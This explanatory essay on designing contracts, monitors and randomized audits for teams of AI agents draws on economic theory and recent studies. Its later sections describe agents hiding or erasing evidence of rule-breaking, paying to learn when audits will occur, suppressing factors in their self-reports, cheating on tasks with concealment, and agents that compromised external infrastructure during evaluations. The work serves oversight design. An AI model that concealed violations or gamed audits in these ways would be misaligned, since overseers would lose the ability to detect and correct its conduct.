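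A group of Grok agents shows how a temporary rule can become permanent. With 70 tons in the lake, they agreed that each would catch exactly 6 tons in the coming month. The program contained no end date, so it would set every later catch at 6 tons until the agents replaced it. Under that rule, the group would catch 360 tons over 12 months. If the agents had instead agreed to share whatever was above 50 tons, their catch would have risen as the lake recovered, from 20 tons in the first month to 50 in each later month, for a total of 570.

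In a variant of the game, the remaining fish multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5. From a full lake, the agents could take 33 tons in a poor month or 60 in a good one, and the lake would be full again the next month. Huang and colleagues treat the growth rate as something a contract can't refer to. But if the agents don't know the rate when they fish, the problem is a lack of information, and prosocial agents face it too. The proof that sufficiently prosocial agents can achieve the highest welfare assumes they know enough to identify the best actions.

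### Do agents have to be prosocial?

Huang and colleagues conclude that mechanisms are not enough and that developers must build agents to be intrinsically prosocial. In their model, a prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times welfare, so an agent with λ = 0 is selfish. In the database game, an agent with λ above 1 makes the choice that is better for welfare in both busy and quiet hours, without any contract. In a busy hour, flooding raises its own payoff by 1 but lowers welfare by 1, so it holds back. In a quiet hour, flooding raises both, so it floods.

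The experiments seem to support this. Agents with the group goal almost always reached the best outcome in the two-player games. In the fishing game, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fishery last about four months longer.

However, a line in the prompt made an agent prosocial. It instructed the agent to maximise the group's catch, and explained that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. The two-player prompts also listed the payoffs, so an agent only had to find the highest total and follow its instructions. The results show that models can do this, but they provide little evidence about whether developers can train a lasting concern for others into a model, or whether that concern would survive a deployer's instruction to favour the deployer.

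A contract can sometimes create the same incentive. If five fishing agents pool their catch and share it equally, even a selfish agent does best when the total is as high as possible. The code contracts allowed transfers that could have done this. Equal sharing would also solve the effort game above, since each agent would get 10 if both worked hard, 9.5 if only one did and 6 if neither did. But those payoffs include the cost of effort, which is usually as hard to verify as effort itself. Prosocial agents have an advantage there because they need no proof of anyone's effort.

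The results for agents with neither goal in their instructions also weaken the claim that prosociality is necessary. With an unenforced prose contract, these agents reached the best outcome in 89% of prisoner's dilemmas and 94% of stag hunts, although the contract couldn't mention effort. One of the prompts used with such a contract told the model to "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", so obedience may explain much of their success.

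Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played the simpler games without a contract or a goal in the prompt. They assumed that a model chooses actions with higher payoffs more often, but not always, and expects the other player to do the same. The estimates were 0.11 for GPT-5.4, zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok, and 4.10 for GPT-4o. The estimate for GPT-4o had no clear upper limit. A negative value would have fitted the GPT-5.4 Mini data better, but the method did not allow one.

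The researchers conclude that most of these models are not prosocial by default. Yet λ does not look like a fixed trait. Gemma's estimate is zero, and without a contract it never reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, but it did every time when it had an unenforced prose contract. The scenarios also gave payoffs in numbers, and in Cobben and colleagues' experiments numerical payoffs made models choose more selfishly.

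Even if training could make agents reliably prosocial, each deployer would have a reason to choose a selfish one. If A's deployer uses a prosocial agent and B's uses a selfish one, A gets −3 and B gets 0 in the original database game. The deployers then face the same dilemma as their agents. Huang and colleagues found that a single selfish agent can make the shared resource collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality before cooperating, which would add prosociality to the things that someone has to verify.

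### Prose contracts and code contracts

In these experiments, the code contracts were enforced and the prose contracts were not, so comparing the two also compares enforced with unenforced agreements. Enforcement clearly mattered for selfish agents, which reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma about four times as often under code. Agents with neither goal did about as well under prose as under code in the prisoner's dilemma, and better under prose in the stag hunt.

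Some of the effect comes just from announcing enforcement. Huang and colleagues ran small tests on one model, Grok, using the same fixed contract in every run and changing only whether the prompt said it would be enforced. In two-player games without hidden effort, Grok broke the contract 4% of the time when told it would be enforced and 27% otherwise. In the fishing game, where the contract set a cap of 3 tons, the figures were 51% and 85%.

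Code contracts also enforce bad rules. Selfish fishing agents tried to exceed the cap in 28% of rounds under code contracts, but the program reduced their catch to comply. Under prose contracts they tried to in 39% of rounds, and nothing stopped them. This may partly explain why code did worse in the fishing game, where many caps were needlessly low.

A contract written in prose can refer to "careful monitoring" or "unreasonable load", but someone has to decide what these phrases mean in each case. A program applies its rules without a judge, but only to the data it receives. Translating prose into code can also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues did not measure how faithful their programs were to the prose, though they report that models seemed good at translating it.

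One of their examples contains an error. The GPT-4o group's agreement says that an agent that exceeds its limit must forfeit its catch for the next two months, but the program sets a counter to two and subtracts one at the end of the same month, so the agent loses only one month's catch. The program also punishes an agent for requesting too much, even though it has already cut the actual catch to the cap.

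Huang and colleagues drew on Ian Grigg's idea of a Ricardian contract, which combines the two forms. The human-language text is binding, and software carries it out as well as it can. This still requires a judge, but only to settle disputes by going back to the text.

### Finding what a draft leaves out

A designer can begin by listing the facts that change which action is best, such as the hour, the size of a query or the effort behind a piece of work. For each fact that the draft contract leaves out, the designer estimates how often it matters and how much welfare is lost when it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which in the database example is 2*q* for a contract with no fine.

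The list will miss things, so the designer also needs to test the draft with agents that look for ways around it. The designer can tell one set of agents to maximise their own payoff and another to maximise the group's total, and record both compliance and welfare. Comparing these results helps to locate the fault. Measured by compliance alone, the hidden-effort contracts would have looked successful, since selfish agents cooperated in 98% of stag hunts.

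| Result of the trial | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Selfish agents break the contract | The penalty is too small, or enforcement is unreliable |
| Selfish agents comply but welfare is low, and group-minded agents do much better | The contract ignores something the agents know |
| Both sets of agents comply and welfare is low | The rule itself is bad, or nobody has the necessary information |

The last pattern appeared in a set of five fishing runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents, code contracts and variable growth. The lake survived in all five, but in three of them each agent caught only about one ton per month.

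A code contract also needs ordinary software tests. Running the code through the three months after a violation would have revealed the missing month in the GPT-4o group's penalty. In the fishing experiment, the coding model was told to mark any clause it could not implement. Those marks show the designer what the program leaves out, although the model may overlook or misread a clause without marking it. Since the agents so rarely revised bad contracts, a rule is safer if it adjusts to the state, like the one that shares everything above 50 tons, or expires on a fixed date.

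When a trial shows that the contract is missing a feature, the designer should consider who controls the record of that feature before adding it. For example, if the fine for flooding applies only in busy hours, an agent that can make a busy hour look quiet in the record can flood without paying.

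## Checking that a deviation can be seen and traced to one agent

A record can be wrong even if no agent can alter it. For contracts that refer only to states, *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023, the conference version of their work on contracts) requires that compliance and each agent's deviation never leave the same evidence. This condition fails if honest behavior is ever flagged as a deviation, whether that happens once in a million hours or half the time.

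### Flag rates

A designer can instead ask how often the evidence is right. The monitor is whatever checks the agents' behaviour. It flags a defecting agent with probability *q* and a cooperating agent with probability *f*. A flagged agent pays *t* to the other.

By defecting in the database game, an agent gains 1 and raises its expected payment from *ft* to *qt*. What it receives depends only on whether the monitor flags the other agent. The contract therefore deters defection if

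(*q* − *f*)*t* > 1.

With a perfect monitor, this reduces to the earlier condition that *t* exceed 1. If *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05, the transfer of 1.5 still deters defection, because defecting costs an agent 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 on average. If *q* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1, defecting costs only 0.75 on average, so *t* would have to exceed 2.

False flags do not lower welfare here, since the money only passes between the agents, but they can favour one agent. If A's honest jobs come in bursts, the monitor might flag A in 10% of hours and B in 2%. With a transfer of 1.5, A then loses 0.12 an hour on average, though it still does much better than under mutual defection.

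When the contract works, no agent defects, so any agent that is fined is innocent. If the designer therefore waives the fines, the agents lose their reason to cooperate. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, finds the same oddity in contracts for hidden effort. The best contract pays the agent as if the employer were inferring from the results how hard it had worked, although the employer already knows that the contract will make it work hard.

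### When an agent can pay only so much

If an agent can pay at most *K*, the contract can deter it only if *q* − *f* exceeds 1/*K*. At *K* = 1.5, the two rates must differ by more than two thirds, so the monitor with rates of 0.6 and 0.1 is not good enough.

Better evidence can make up for a low cap on fines. Suppose the designer runs the weaker monitor four times an hour and fines an agent only if at least two of the checks flag it. If the errors are independent, this rule fines 82% of defectors and 5% of cooperators, and a fine of 1.31 is enough. Repeating the check would add nothing if all four readings came from the same faulty meter. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra signal is valuable only if it reveals something about the agent's action that the existing signals do not. A record of how busy the whole network was can meet this condition, because it helps to distinguish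 an agent's own flooding from an outside cause.

The designer can often choose how strict the monitor is. Suppose the monitor measures load with normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Its readings average 10 for an agent that queries at the moderate rate and 12 for one that floods. It flags any reading above a limit.

| Limit | Defectors flagged | Cooperators flagged | Fine must exceed | Average paid by a cooperator at that fine |
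|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 84% | 16% | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 13 | 16% | 0.13% | 6.36 | 0.009 |
| 14 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 44 | 0.001 |

A higher limit means fining innocent agents less often, but it requires a much larger fine. Holmström recounts a result by James Mirrlees for normally distributed errors. Raising the limit and the penalty together can bring the outcome as close as desired to the ideal, though never all the way. In the ideal outcome, the agent works hard and bears no risk. This works only if there is no bound on how much a penalty can hurt the agent. An agent that can pay at most 3 cannot pay the fines in the last two rows.

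Holmström also describes a case in which the ideal is attainable. If a compliant agent can never produce certain results, penalizing only those results never punishes an innocent agent. This holds even if compliant and defecting agents can otherwise produce the same results. With *f* = 0 and *q* = 0.2, for example, any fine above 5 deters defection, although the monitor misses four defections in five.

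### Evidence that does not show who did it

Now suppose the log records an overload but looks the same whichever agent caused it. A contract may tie transfers to the log in any way, as long as they sum to zero. Let *x* be the amount by which A's average transfer falls when one agent defects instead of both cooperating. Because the log looks the same either way, *x* is the same whether A or B defects. B's transfer is always the negative of A's, so B's average transfer rises by *x*.

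To deter A, *x* must be at least 1, but to deter B, it must be at most −1. No number satisfies both conditions, so no budget-balanced contract can keep both agents cooperating, however large the fines and even if the log records every overload. The contract can deter one agent, for instance by making A pay B 1.5 after every overload, but B then gains 2.5 by flooding.

Many monitors can identify the culprit some of the time. Let *m* be the probability that the monitor flags an innocent agent when the other defects. A defector then pays *t* with probability *q* and receives *t* with probability *m*. If false flags are equally common for both agents when nobody defects, the condition becomes (*q* − *m*)*t* > 1. The earlier formula is the special case *m* = *f*, in which one agent's defection doesn't affect how often the monitor flags the other.

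Suppose the monitor detects 80% of defections by a single agent and flags exactly one agent each time. The fine needed to deter defection depends on how often the monitor flags the agent that defected.

| Right agent identified | *q* | *m* | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.80 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 6.25 |
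| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | No fine is enough |

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a similar impossibility for teams that share what they produce. Suppose two agents build a dataset together. Each chooses an effort *e* at a cost of *e*²/2, and the dataset is worth the sum of their efforts. The surplus is highest, at 1, when each chooses an effort of 1. If they split the dataset's value equally, each receives half of what its extra effort adds, so each chooses 1/2 and the surplus falls to 0.75.

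No other way of dividing the value achieves the full surplus. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that completes Holmström's proof, explains why. Suppose the dataset turns out to be worth slightly less than 2. Nobody knows who shirked, so each agent must lose at least as much as it would have saved by shirking. With two agents, their combined pay must therefore fall by about twice the missing value, but budget balance allows it to fall only by the missing value.

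### An outsider who takes the money

Holmström's remedy is to give up budget balance and let an outsider administer the payments. In the dataset example, each agent could receive 1 if the dataset is worth at least 2 and nothing otherwise, with the outsider keeping whatever the agents produced. If the other agent does its part, an agent gains 0.5 by working and nothing by shirking. Both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because an agent working alone would have to spend 2 on effort to earn 1.

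In the database game, both agents could pay the outsider 1.5 whenever the log shows an overload. Suppose this happens 80% of the time when one agent floods and 5% of the time when neither does. Flooding alone then raises an agent's expected fine by 1.125, so both can cooperate even though nobody knows who caused any particular overload. When neither floods, they still pay an average of 0.15 an hour between them. The outsider can return this amount as a fixed payment in advance without weakening the deterrent.

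However, cooperation is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the log shows an overload 95% of the time when both agents flood. If B floods, A gains 1 by flooding too and adds only 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 to its expected fine. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and it is worse than before because each agent also pays an average of 1.425 in fines.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, point out that the outsider's own incentives can make the whole scheme lose credibility, and suggest this as a reason why direct monitoring is more common. In the database example, if B alone floods, it loses a net 0.125, but the outsider's expected income rises from 0.15 to 2.40. If the outsider secretly pays B 0.20 to flood, both gain and A loses 3.125. The fines should therefore go to someone who cannot influence the agents or the log. Destroying the money would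 also remove this incentive, but then nobody could return the 0.15 an hour that honest agents pay.

The impossibility result assumes that agents care only about their average payments. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that when agents are averse to risk, Holmström's remedy may no longer achieve the ideal, while a budget-balanced "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent after a bad result, sometimes can. With two agents, a coin toss after each overload could decide which pays the other, so neither would lose money on average. But if each agent counts a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, a toss for an amount *T* is as bad for it as losing *T*/2. With the same overload rates, a toss for more than 2.67 would deter both. A designer would first have to test whether the agents weigh losses this way.

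### Repeated interaction with noisy evidence

Agents that meet repeatedly can punish defection without an outsider, but they face the same problems with evidence. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean cheating or weak demand.

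Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, describes Green and Porter's strategy. When the price falls below a trigger, every firm raises its output for a fixed number of periods, causing a price war, and then returns to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand triggers every price war. The firms must still fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. A lower trigger makes price wars rarer but cheating more tempting, while longer wars deter cheating but sacrifice more profit. The firms therefore cannot earn the full monopoly profit.

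Grim trigger does much worse in the database game if the only evidence is a shared overload log. With false overloads in 5% of rounds, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average before one ends it permanently. The agents can do better by forgiving most overloads and using a shared random draw to decide when to stop cooperating. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calculates the best that this approach can achieve in a similar game. Applied to the database game, with *q* and *f* as the overload rates when one agent floods and when neither does, the calculation gives each agent an average payoff per round of

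−1 − *f*/(*q* − *f*).

This is −1.07 for rates of 0.8 and 0.05, and −1.20 for rates of 0.6 and 0.1. The loss equals what an honest agent would pay an outsider in false fines if the fine were just large enough to deter flooding. Once the chance of another round is high enough for cooperation to start, raising it further does not help. The agents can forgive more overloads, but they lose more future rounds each time cooperation breaks down permanently. With a 95% chance of another round and rates of 0.8 and 0.05, they need to stop cooperating permanently after about 7.5% of overloads.

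They can avoid this loss if the monitor flags each agent separately. In Wolitzky's solution, a flagged agent pays the other 1/(*q* − *f*), and if it refuses, both defect forever. With *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the payment is 1.33. An agent prefers to pay if the chance of another round is above 4/7, because refusing lowers its payoff by 1 in every later round. The payments cancel out on average, so each agent gets −1 per round, as it would with a perfect monitor.

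Even the payments are unnecessary if the agents are patient enough. A flagged agent can compensate the other by cooperating for a while as the other defects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give conditions under which such strategies can come close to any feasible outcome that gives every agent more than the others could hold it down to. Levin explains that they involve two kinds of identification:

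- Each agent's actions must be statistically distinguishable, so that changing its action changes the probabilities of the different kinds of evidence.
- For any two agents, there must be some combination of actions from which a deviation by one has a different effect on those probabilities from a deviation by the other.

These conditions are much weaker than the requirement that the evidence never overlap. A log that identifies the right agent 60% of the time can satisfy them, even though no single entry is proof. But they do require varied evidence. According to *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), an economist's notes on the paper, a suitable combination almost always exists if there are at least as many possible outcomes as any two agents have actions between them. The database game would need four outcomes, but a log that shows only whether there was an overload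 has two.

Levin also explains why patient agents usually get close to the best outcome but don't reach it. To average the highest possible payoff, they would have to receive it in every round, whatever the evidence. The evidence would then have no consequences, so someone would defect.

### Larger groups

Collective punishment deters cheating much less as a group grows. Suppose a shared log shows only the total load, each agent adds its own random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and flooding adds 1 to the total. Everyone pays a fine when the total is above its usual median. In a group of four, one agent's flooding raises the chance of a fine by 19 percentage points, so a fine of 5.3 deters it. In a group of 100, flooding raises the chance by only 4 points, so the fine must exceed 25. Even when no agent floods, everyone pays the fine half the time.

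Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, analyse how much information a large group needs when every agent's behaviour has some random variation. Suppose the group checks *M* of its *N* members at random in each round and publishes what they did. If δ measures how much the agents value the next round relative to this one, cooperation is possible when

(1 − δ)*N* log(*N*)/*M*

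is small. Twice as many agents therefore need slightly more than twice as many checks, or correspondingly more patience. The logarithm may not be necessary, but the rest of the requirement is. If (1 − δ)*N* is large compared with the amount of information the monitoring can carry, agents act almost as if there were no future. With collective punishment alone, the patience required grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

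Sugaya and Wolitzky note that large human groups seem to rely on checking members individually. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members, monitors each producer's sales. It regularly searches rule-breakers' premises and seizes their syrup, and it can fine them. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that the producers comply because they fear a price war.

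### Teams of AI agents

Errors made by teams of language-model agents are often hard to trace to one agent. In the systems that Rauba and colleagues describe, a supervisor combines the sub-agents' outputs into one result, for example by a vote. If that result is wrong, it may not show which sub-agent was careless. Asking the sub-agents may not help either, because, according to Rauba and colleagues, an agent typically writes its explanation after making the decision and may leave out the reasoning that produced it.

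Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who sees only a noisy measure of a team's total output. Each agent earns a fixed amount plus a bonus for every unit of measured output, and chooses how much effort to exert. Ray assumes that the agents dislike swings in their pay, because a very low payoff could use up a machine's budget and make it power down. A larger bonus brings out more effort but also makes pay swing more, and the designer must compensate the agents for that.

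The measurement error grows faster than the team, so when monitoring gets worse, the designer can reduce either the bonus or the team's size. Suppose the variance of the error rises with the square of the team's size, and the best team has ten agents, each with a bonus of half the price of a unit. If the variance then quadruples at every team size, the best response is to cut the team to five and keep the bonus unchanged. A designer who kept all ten agents would have to cut the bonus to a fifth of the price. Ray proves that the best bonus is independent of the noise only if the variance is proportional to some power of the team's size. For other patterns, changing the team's size offsets only part of the change in noise.

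Ray's designer acts as a budget breaker. If ten agents each earn half the sale price for every unit of measured output, one extra unit costs the designer five times that price. The designer recovers the money by charging the agents fixed fees, modeled as negative base pay. Once the fees are settled, the designer would profit from lower output, the kind of temptation Eswaran and Kotwal warned about. The designer in the model has no way to reduce output, but a real designer might control the agents' tools or computing budget.

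An AI supervisor can make the measurements more accurate, but in Ray's model nobody sees how thoroughly it checks, so it needs an incentive too. Ray gives it a bonus based on the same team output, and it checks the agents because more accurate measurement makes its pay steadier. A supervisor that was indifferent to risk would not check at all under this contract, since checking has a cost and does not raise its average pay. Hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only at intermediate levels of noise. With very little noise, a fixed monitoring system is good enough, and with too much, motivating the supervisor costs more than its work is worth.

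These results come from theory and numerical simulations. Ray suggests testing them in settings such as autonomous driving and manufacturing. The main results also assume identical agents, and Ray expects that the bonus will no longer be exactly independent of the noise when agents differ.

### Estimating the rates from test runs

A designer can estimate *q*, *f* and *m* by running the monitor on agents whose behaviour is known. For the database game, this takes four sets of runs: neither agent floods, only A floods, only B floods, and both flood. Suppose the first three sets have 200 runs each and give these counts.

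| Who floods | Monitor flags A | Monitor flags B | Monitor flags neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 190 |
| A only | 144 | 16 | 40 |
| B only | 56 | 104 | 40 |

When A floods, it pays in 72% of runs and receives a payment in 8%, so a fine above 1/0.64 = 1.56 deters it. When B floods, the figures are 52% and 28%, so the fine must exceed 1/0.24 = 4.17. Pooling the two agents would make a fine of 2.28 look sufficient for both, although it would not deter B.

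Separate fines can be lower than a shared fine. A fine of 1.70 for A and 3.00 for B deters both, partly because B collects less when the monitor wrongly flags A. But an honest B now loses about 0.03 per round to an honest A. The runs in which both agents flood show whether cooperating is still best when the other agent defects. If it is not, mutual defection may remain an equilibrium, as it did with the shared fine.

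The designer also needs enough runs to estimate *q* − *f* precisely. Suppose a different monitor flags 160 of 200 defectors and 10 of 200 cooperators, and one agent's defection does not affect the other's flags. The estimate is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.81. Even at the lower end, a fine of 1.5 is just large enough. With the same rates from 50 runs of each kind, the interval would extend down to 0.62, and a safe fine would be at least 1.61. Zero false flags in 300 honest runs would still be compatible with a rate of up to 1%. More runs would lower that limit but never to zero, so no number of tests can establish that the evidence never overlaps.

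The choice of runs matters as much as the number. If the designer tells an agent to flood, it may do so crudely, which makes *q* look too high. Some runs should therefore let agents find their own profitable deviations. The fine should be large enough to deter the deviation that is hardest to catch relative to its gain. The honest runs should include the busiest legitimate workloads, since these are likely to cause the most false flags. If one network fault produces ten flags, the designer should count them as one event, because the errors are not independent.

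After deployment, the designer no longer knows which agents are defecting, but can use the overall flag rate to estimate how often they do. If tests gave *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 and the monitor now flags agents 12% of the time, either they are defecting about 9% of the time or the monitor's error rates have changed. Rerunning jobs known to be honest through the monitor can show whether *f* has risen.

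## Setting audits and penalties when evidence can be hidden

Measuring load every hour takes little effort, but checking whether a coding agent ran all the tests it promised requires a careful look at its records, which few designers can do for every piece of work. They can instead audit a random sample and set a penalty large enough to offset the chance that a violation goes unaudited.

### Large penalties and rare audits

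Becker (1974, first published in 1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. A penalty therefore deters an offence when the penalty times the probability of paying it exceeds the gain. Catching a larger share of offenders costs more, but announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing, so the enforcer can save money by auditing rarely and punishing heavily.

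In the database game, an agent gains 1 by flooding. Suppose an audit costs 2 and always reveals flooding. If the designer audits each agent with probability *a* per hour and the penalty is *P*, the expected penalty for flooding is *aP*. This exceeds the gain when *aP* > 1, so the audit rate has to be above 1/*P*. The largest penalty an agent can pay therefore determines how much auditing the designer needs.

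| Largest penalty the agent can pay | Audit rate must exceed | Audit cost per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | No rate is enough | – |

Mutual cooperation is worth 1 more per agent per hour than mutual flooding. With penalties capped at 1.5, the audits cost more than this gain, so the agents would do better without them. Auditing is worthwhile in this game only if an agent can pay a penalty larger than the cost of an audit.

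Audits can also be wrong. If they catch 80% of floods and wrongly flag 5% of honest hours, the earlier condition on flag rates applies to each audit, and an audit rate of 1% requires a penalty above 133. An honest agent then pays 133 about once in 2,000 hours, an average of 0.067 an hour. Its average loss would be the same if the designer audited every hour with a penalty of 1.33. Rare audits therefore replace small, more frequent losses with rare, large ones, which a small deployer may not survive.

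A thorough audit of AI agents can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside team investigating one security incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the agents' records, which included about 1,300 transcripts. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can overload human reviewers instead of deterring violations. If a monitor flags 50 cases an hour and the reviewers can handle 20, each flagged violation has a 40% chance of being reviewed, so the penalty must be two and a half times as large to deter as well as it would if every case were reviewed. When reviewers are overloaded, reducing false flags may deter more violations than catching more of them would.

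When some violations continue, the best penalty also depends on the cost of dealing with them. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) shows that the best fine rises to reflect costs that grow with the number of offenders, but that fixed costs don't affect it directly.

### Why stronger auditing leads to better hiding

So far, we have assumed that the designer controls the chance that an audit finds a violation, but an agent may be able to lower that chance by hiding evidence. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that decides whether to break a rule and, if it does, how much to conceal. The agent's provider, the company that trains it, chooses the audit rate and the penalty.

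Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *k*(*h*) the agent's cost of concealing it to degree *h*, and *q*(*h*) the probability that an audit still finds it. Breaking the rule then earns the agent

*g* − *k*(*h*) − *a q*(*h*) *P*.

The agent has no reason to break the rule if this is zero or less for every *h*. The audit rate must therefore be at least as high as the largest value of

(*g* − *k*(*h*)) / (*q*(*h*) *P*).

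Gans and Holden calculate this deterrence threshold by dividing the net gain from cheating by the probability of detection that remains after concealment, taking the largest such ratio, and dividing it by the sanction. If agents differ in what they gain or how well they conceal, the provider must audit enough to deter the type with the highest threshold.

Suppose flooding gains 1, the penalty is 10, and an agent that floods has three options.

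| Concealment | Cost to the agent | Chance that an audit finds the flooding | Audit rate that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 11% |
| Partial | 0.3 | 40% | 17.5% |
| Thorough | 0.6 | 10% | 40% |

If the agent couldn't conceal anything, auditing 11% of hours would be enough, but with all three options available the designer has to audit 40%. Below 40%, the agent keeps flooding and picks whichever option earns it the most.

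| Audit rate | Best way to flood | Gain from flooding | Share of floods caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No concealment | 0.55 | 4.5% |
| 8% | Partial | 0.38 | 3.2% |
| 20% | Thorough | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| 45% | None pays, so the agent cooperates | – | – |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% cuts the share of floods caught by more than half, although the agent floods every hour in both cases. A designer who counted only detections would think the problem had shrunk. Gans and Holden show that an agent that keeps violating can also do more harm to third parties.

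The agent's choices follow this pattern whatever its options are. Suppose it breaks the rule at audit rate *a* with concealment *h*, and at a higher rate *a′* with concealment *h′*. Since *h* was the better choice at the lower rate,

*k*(*h′*) − *k*(*h*) ≥ *aP*[*q*(*h*) − *q*(*h′*)].

At the higher audit rate *a′*, the agent does better with *h′*, so the same difference in cost is at most *a′P*[*q*(*h*) − *q*(*h′*)]. Both inequalities can hold only if *q*(*h′*) is no higher than *q*(*h*), so raising the audit rate never makes a continuing violation easier to find in an audit. Raising the penalty has the same effect, because the audit rate and the penalty affect the agent only through their product, *aP*.

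### When rare audits are enough

In the example, a penalty of 1,000 would lower the required audit rate from 40% to 0.4%. Gans and Holden prove that a provider that can set penalties as high as it likes can deter every type of agent if and only if every threshold is finite. This requires that every profitable way of hiding a violation leave some chance that an audit will find it.

Now suppose the agent can also erase all the evidence at a cost of 0.9. It gains 0.1 by flooding and then erasing the evidence, and no audit rate or penalty can change that, because an audit would find nothing. If erasing cost 1.1, the agent would lose 0.1 by doing both, so the option wouldn't matter.

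Making evidence hard to hide deters an agent only if the agent itself bears the burden of hiding it. Gans and Holden point out that concealment may use the provider's resources without burdening the agent. Records that the agent can't reach are therefore safer than records that are merely tedious to alter. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tested whether agents would cheat on small coding tasks, kept its log of every action outside the isolated environment where the agents worked.

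Rare audits also work only if the agent can't learn in advance when one is coming. Suppose it can pay 0.3 to find out whether this hour's work will be audited, and floods only when it won't be. It then earns (1 − *a*) − 0.3 on average, which is positive unless the audit rate *a* is at least 70%. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because the agent never pays it. Gans and Holden prove that there is such a minimum audit rate whenever an agent can buy this information, and that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to such purchases. The auditor should therefore choose what to audit after the agent has acted. It should use a random number generator, because *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found that language models asked to pick audit cases at random often chose them predictably.

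An agent can also influence an audit if its own report determines what the auditor checks. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a simulated agent reported how much various factors had influenced an answer, choosing the report with the highest expected score. When the chance of checking a factor depended on its reported influence, the agent gave the true influence for 63.1% of factors and reported zero for the rest. When the audits did not depend on the report, it was truthful about all of them. Making 10% of the auditing independent of the report was enough to bring truthful reporting to about 98%. Language models that saw the rewards in a table also switched from suppressing factors to reporting them truthfully when the audits did not depend on their reports.

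In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to penalties that were too small and a check that was fixed in advance, because the evidence of the main violation survived.

### Making violations less attractive

If an agent can easily erase the evidence, the designer has to make concealment harder or violations less rewarding. Suppose the database's owner adds a priority queue that is worth 0.2 more to an agent than ordinary use. Flooding now gains only 0.8 over the best permitted action, which is less than the 0.9 an agent loses by erasing the evidence, so flooding and then erasing the evidence is no longer worthwhile. With a penalty of 10, the audit rate needed to deter thorough concealment falls from 40% to 20%.

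The temptation to cheat is greatest when a task has no permitted solution. If stopping earns nothing, attempting to cheat takes no effort, and the only penalty for cheating is losing the task's reward, then cheating never leaves the agent worse off than stopping, and it leaves the agent better off unless detection is certain. For example, if the reward is 10 and the provider detects 60% of cheating, cheating earns 4 on average. To make stopping the better choice, the provider could give a credit of more than 4 for stopping, impose an additional penalty of more than 6.67 on a detected cheat, or combine a credit of 2 with an additional penalty of more than 3.33.

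Credit for stopping can make an agent give up too early. Suppose success on a hard task earns the agent 10. An honest attempt takes effort equivalent to 2 and succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent can still collect the credit if it fails. With a credit of 4, success is worth an extra 6, so trying adds 1.8 on average, which is less than the effort, and the agent stops at once. With a credit of 2, success is worth an extra 8, so trying adds 2.4 and the agent makes the attempt. This is a reason to keep the credit low and add a penalty.

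Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches similar conclusions about agents that learn by trial and error. A training penalty on detected cheating can favour concealed cheating even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone. In the model, the penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating whenever avoiding the penalty is worth the effort of concealment and concealed cheating leaves the agent better off than honest work. If a task is unsolvable and cheating and concealment take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, does not always favour concealment.

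Hochberg also proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor finds much less cheating after a correction but the independent monitor doesn't, the system has probably learned to hide its cheating from the training monitor.

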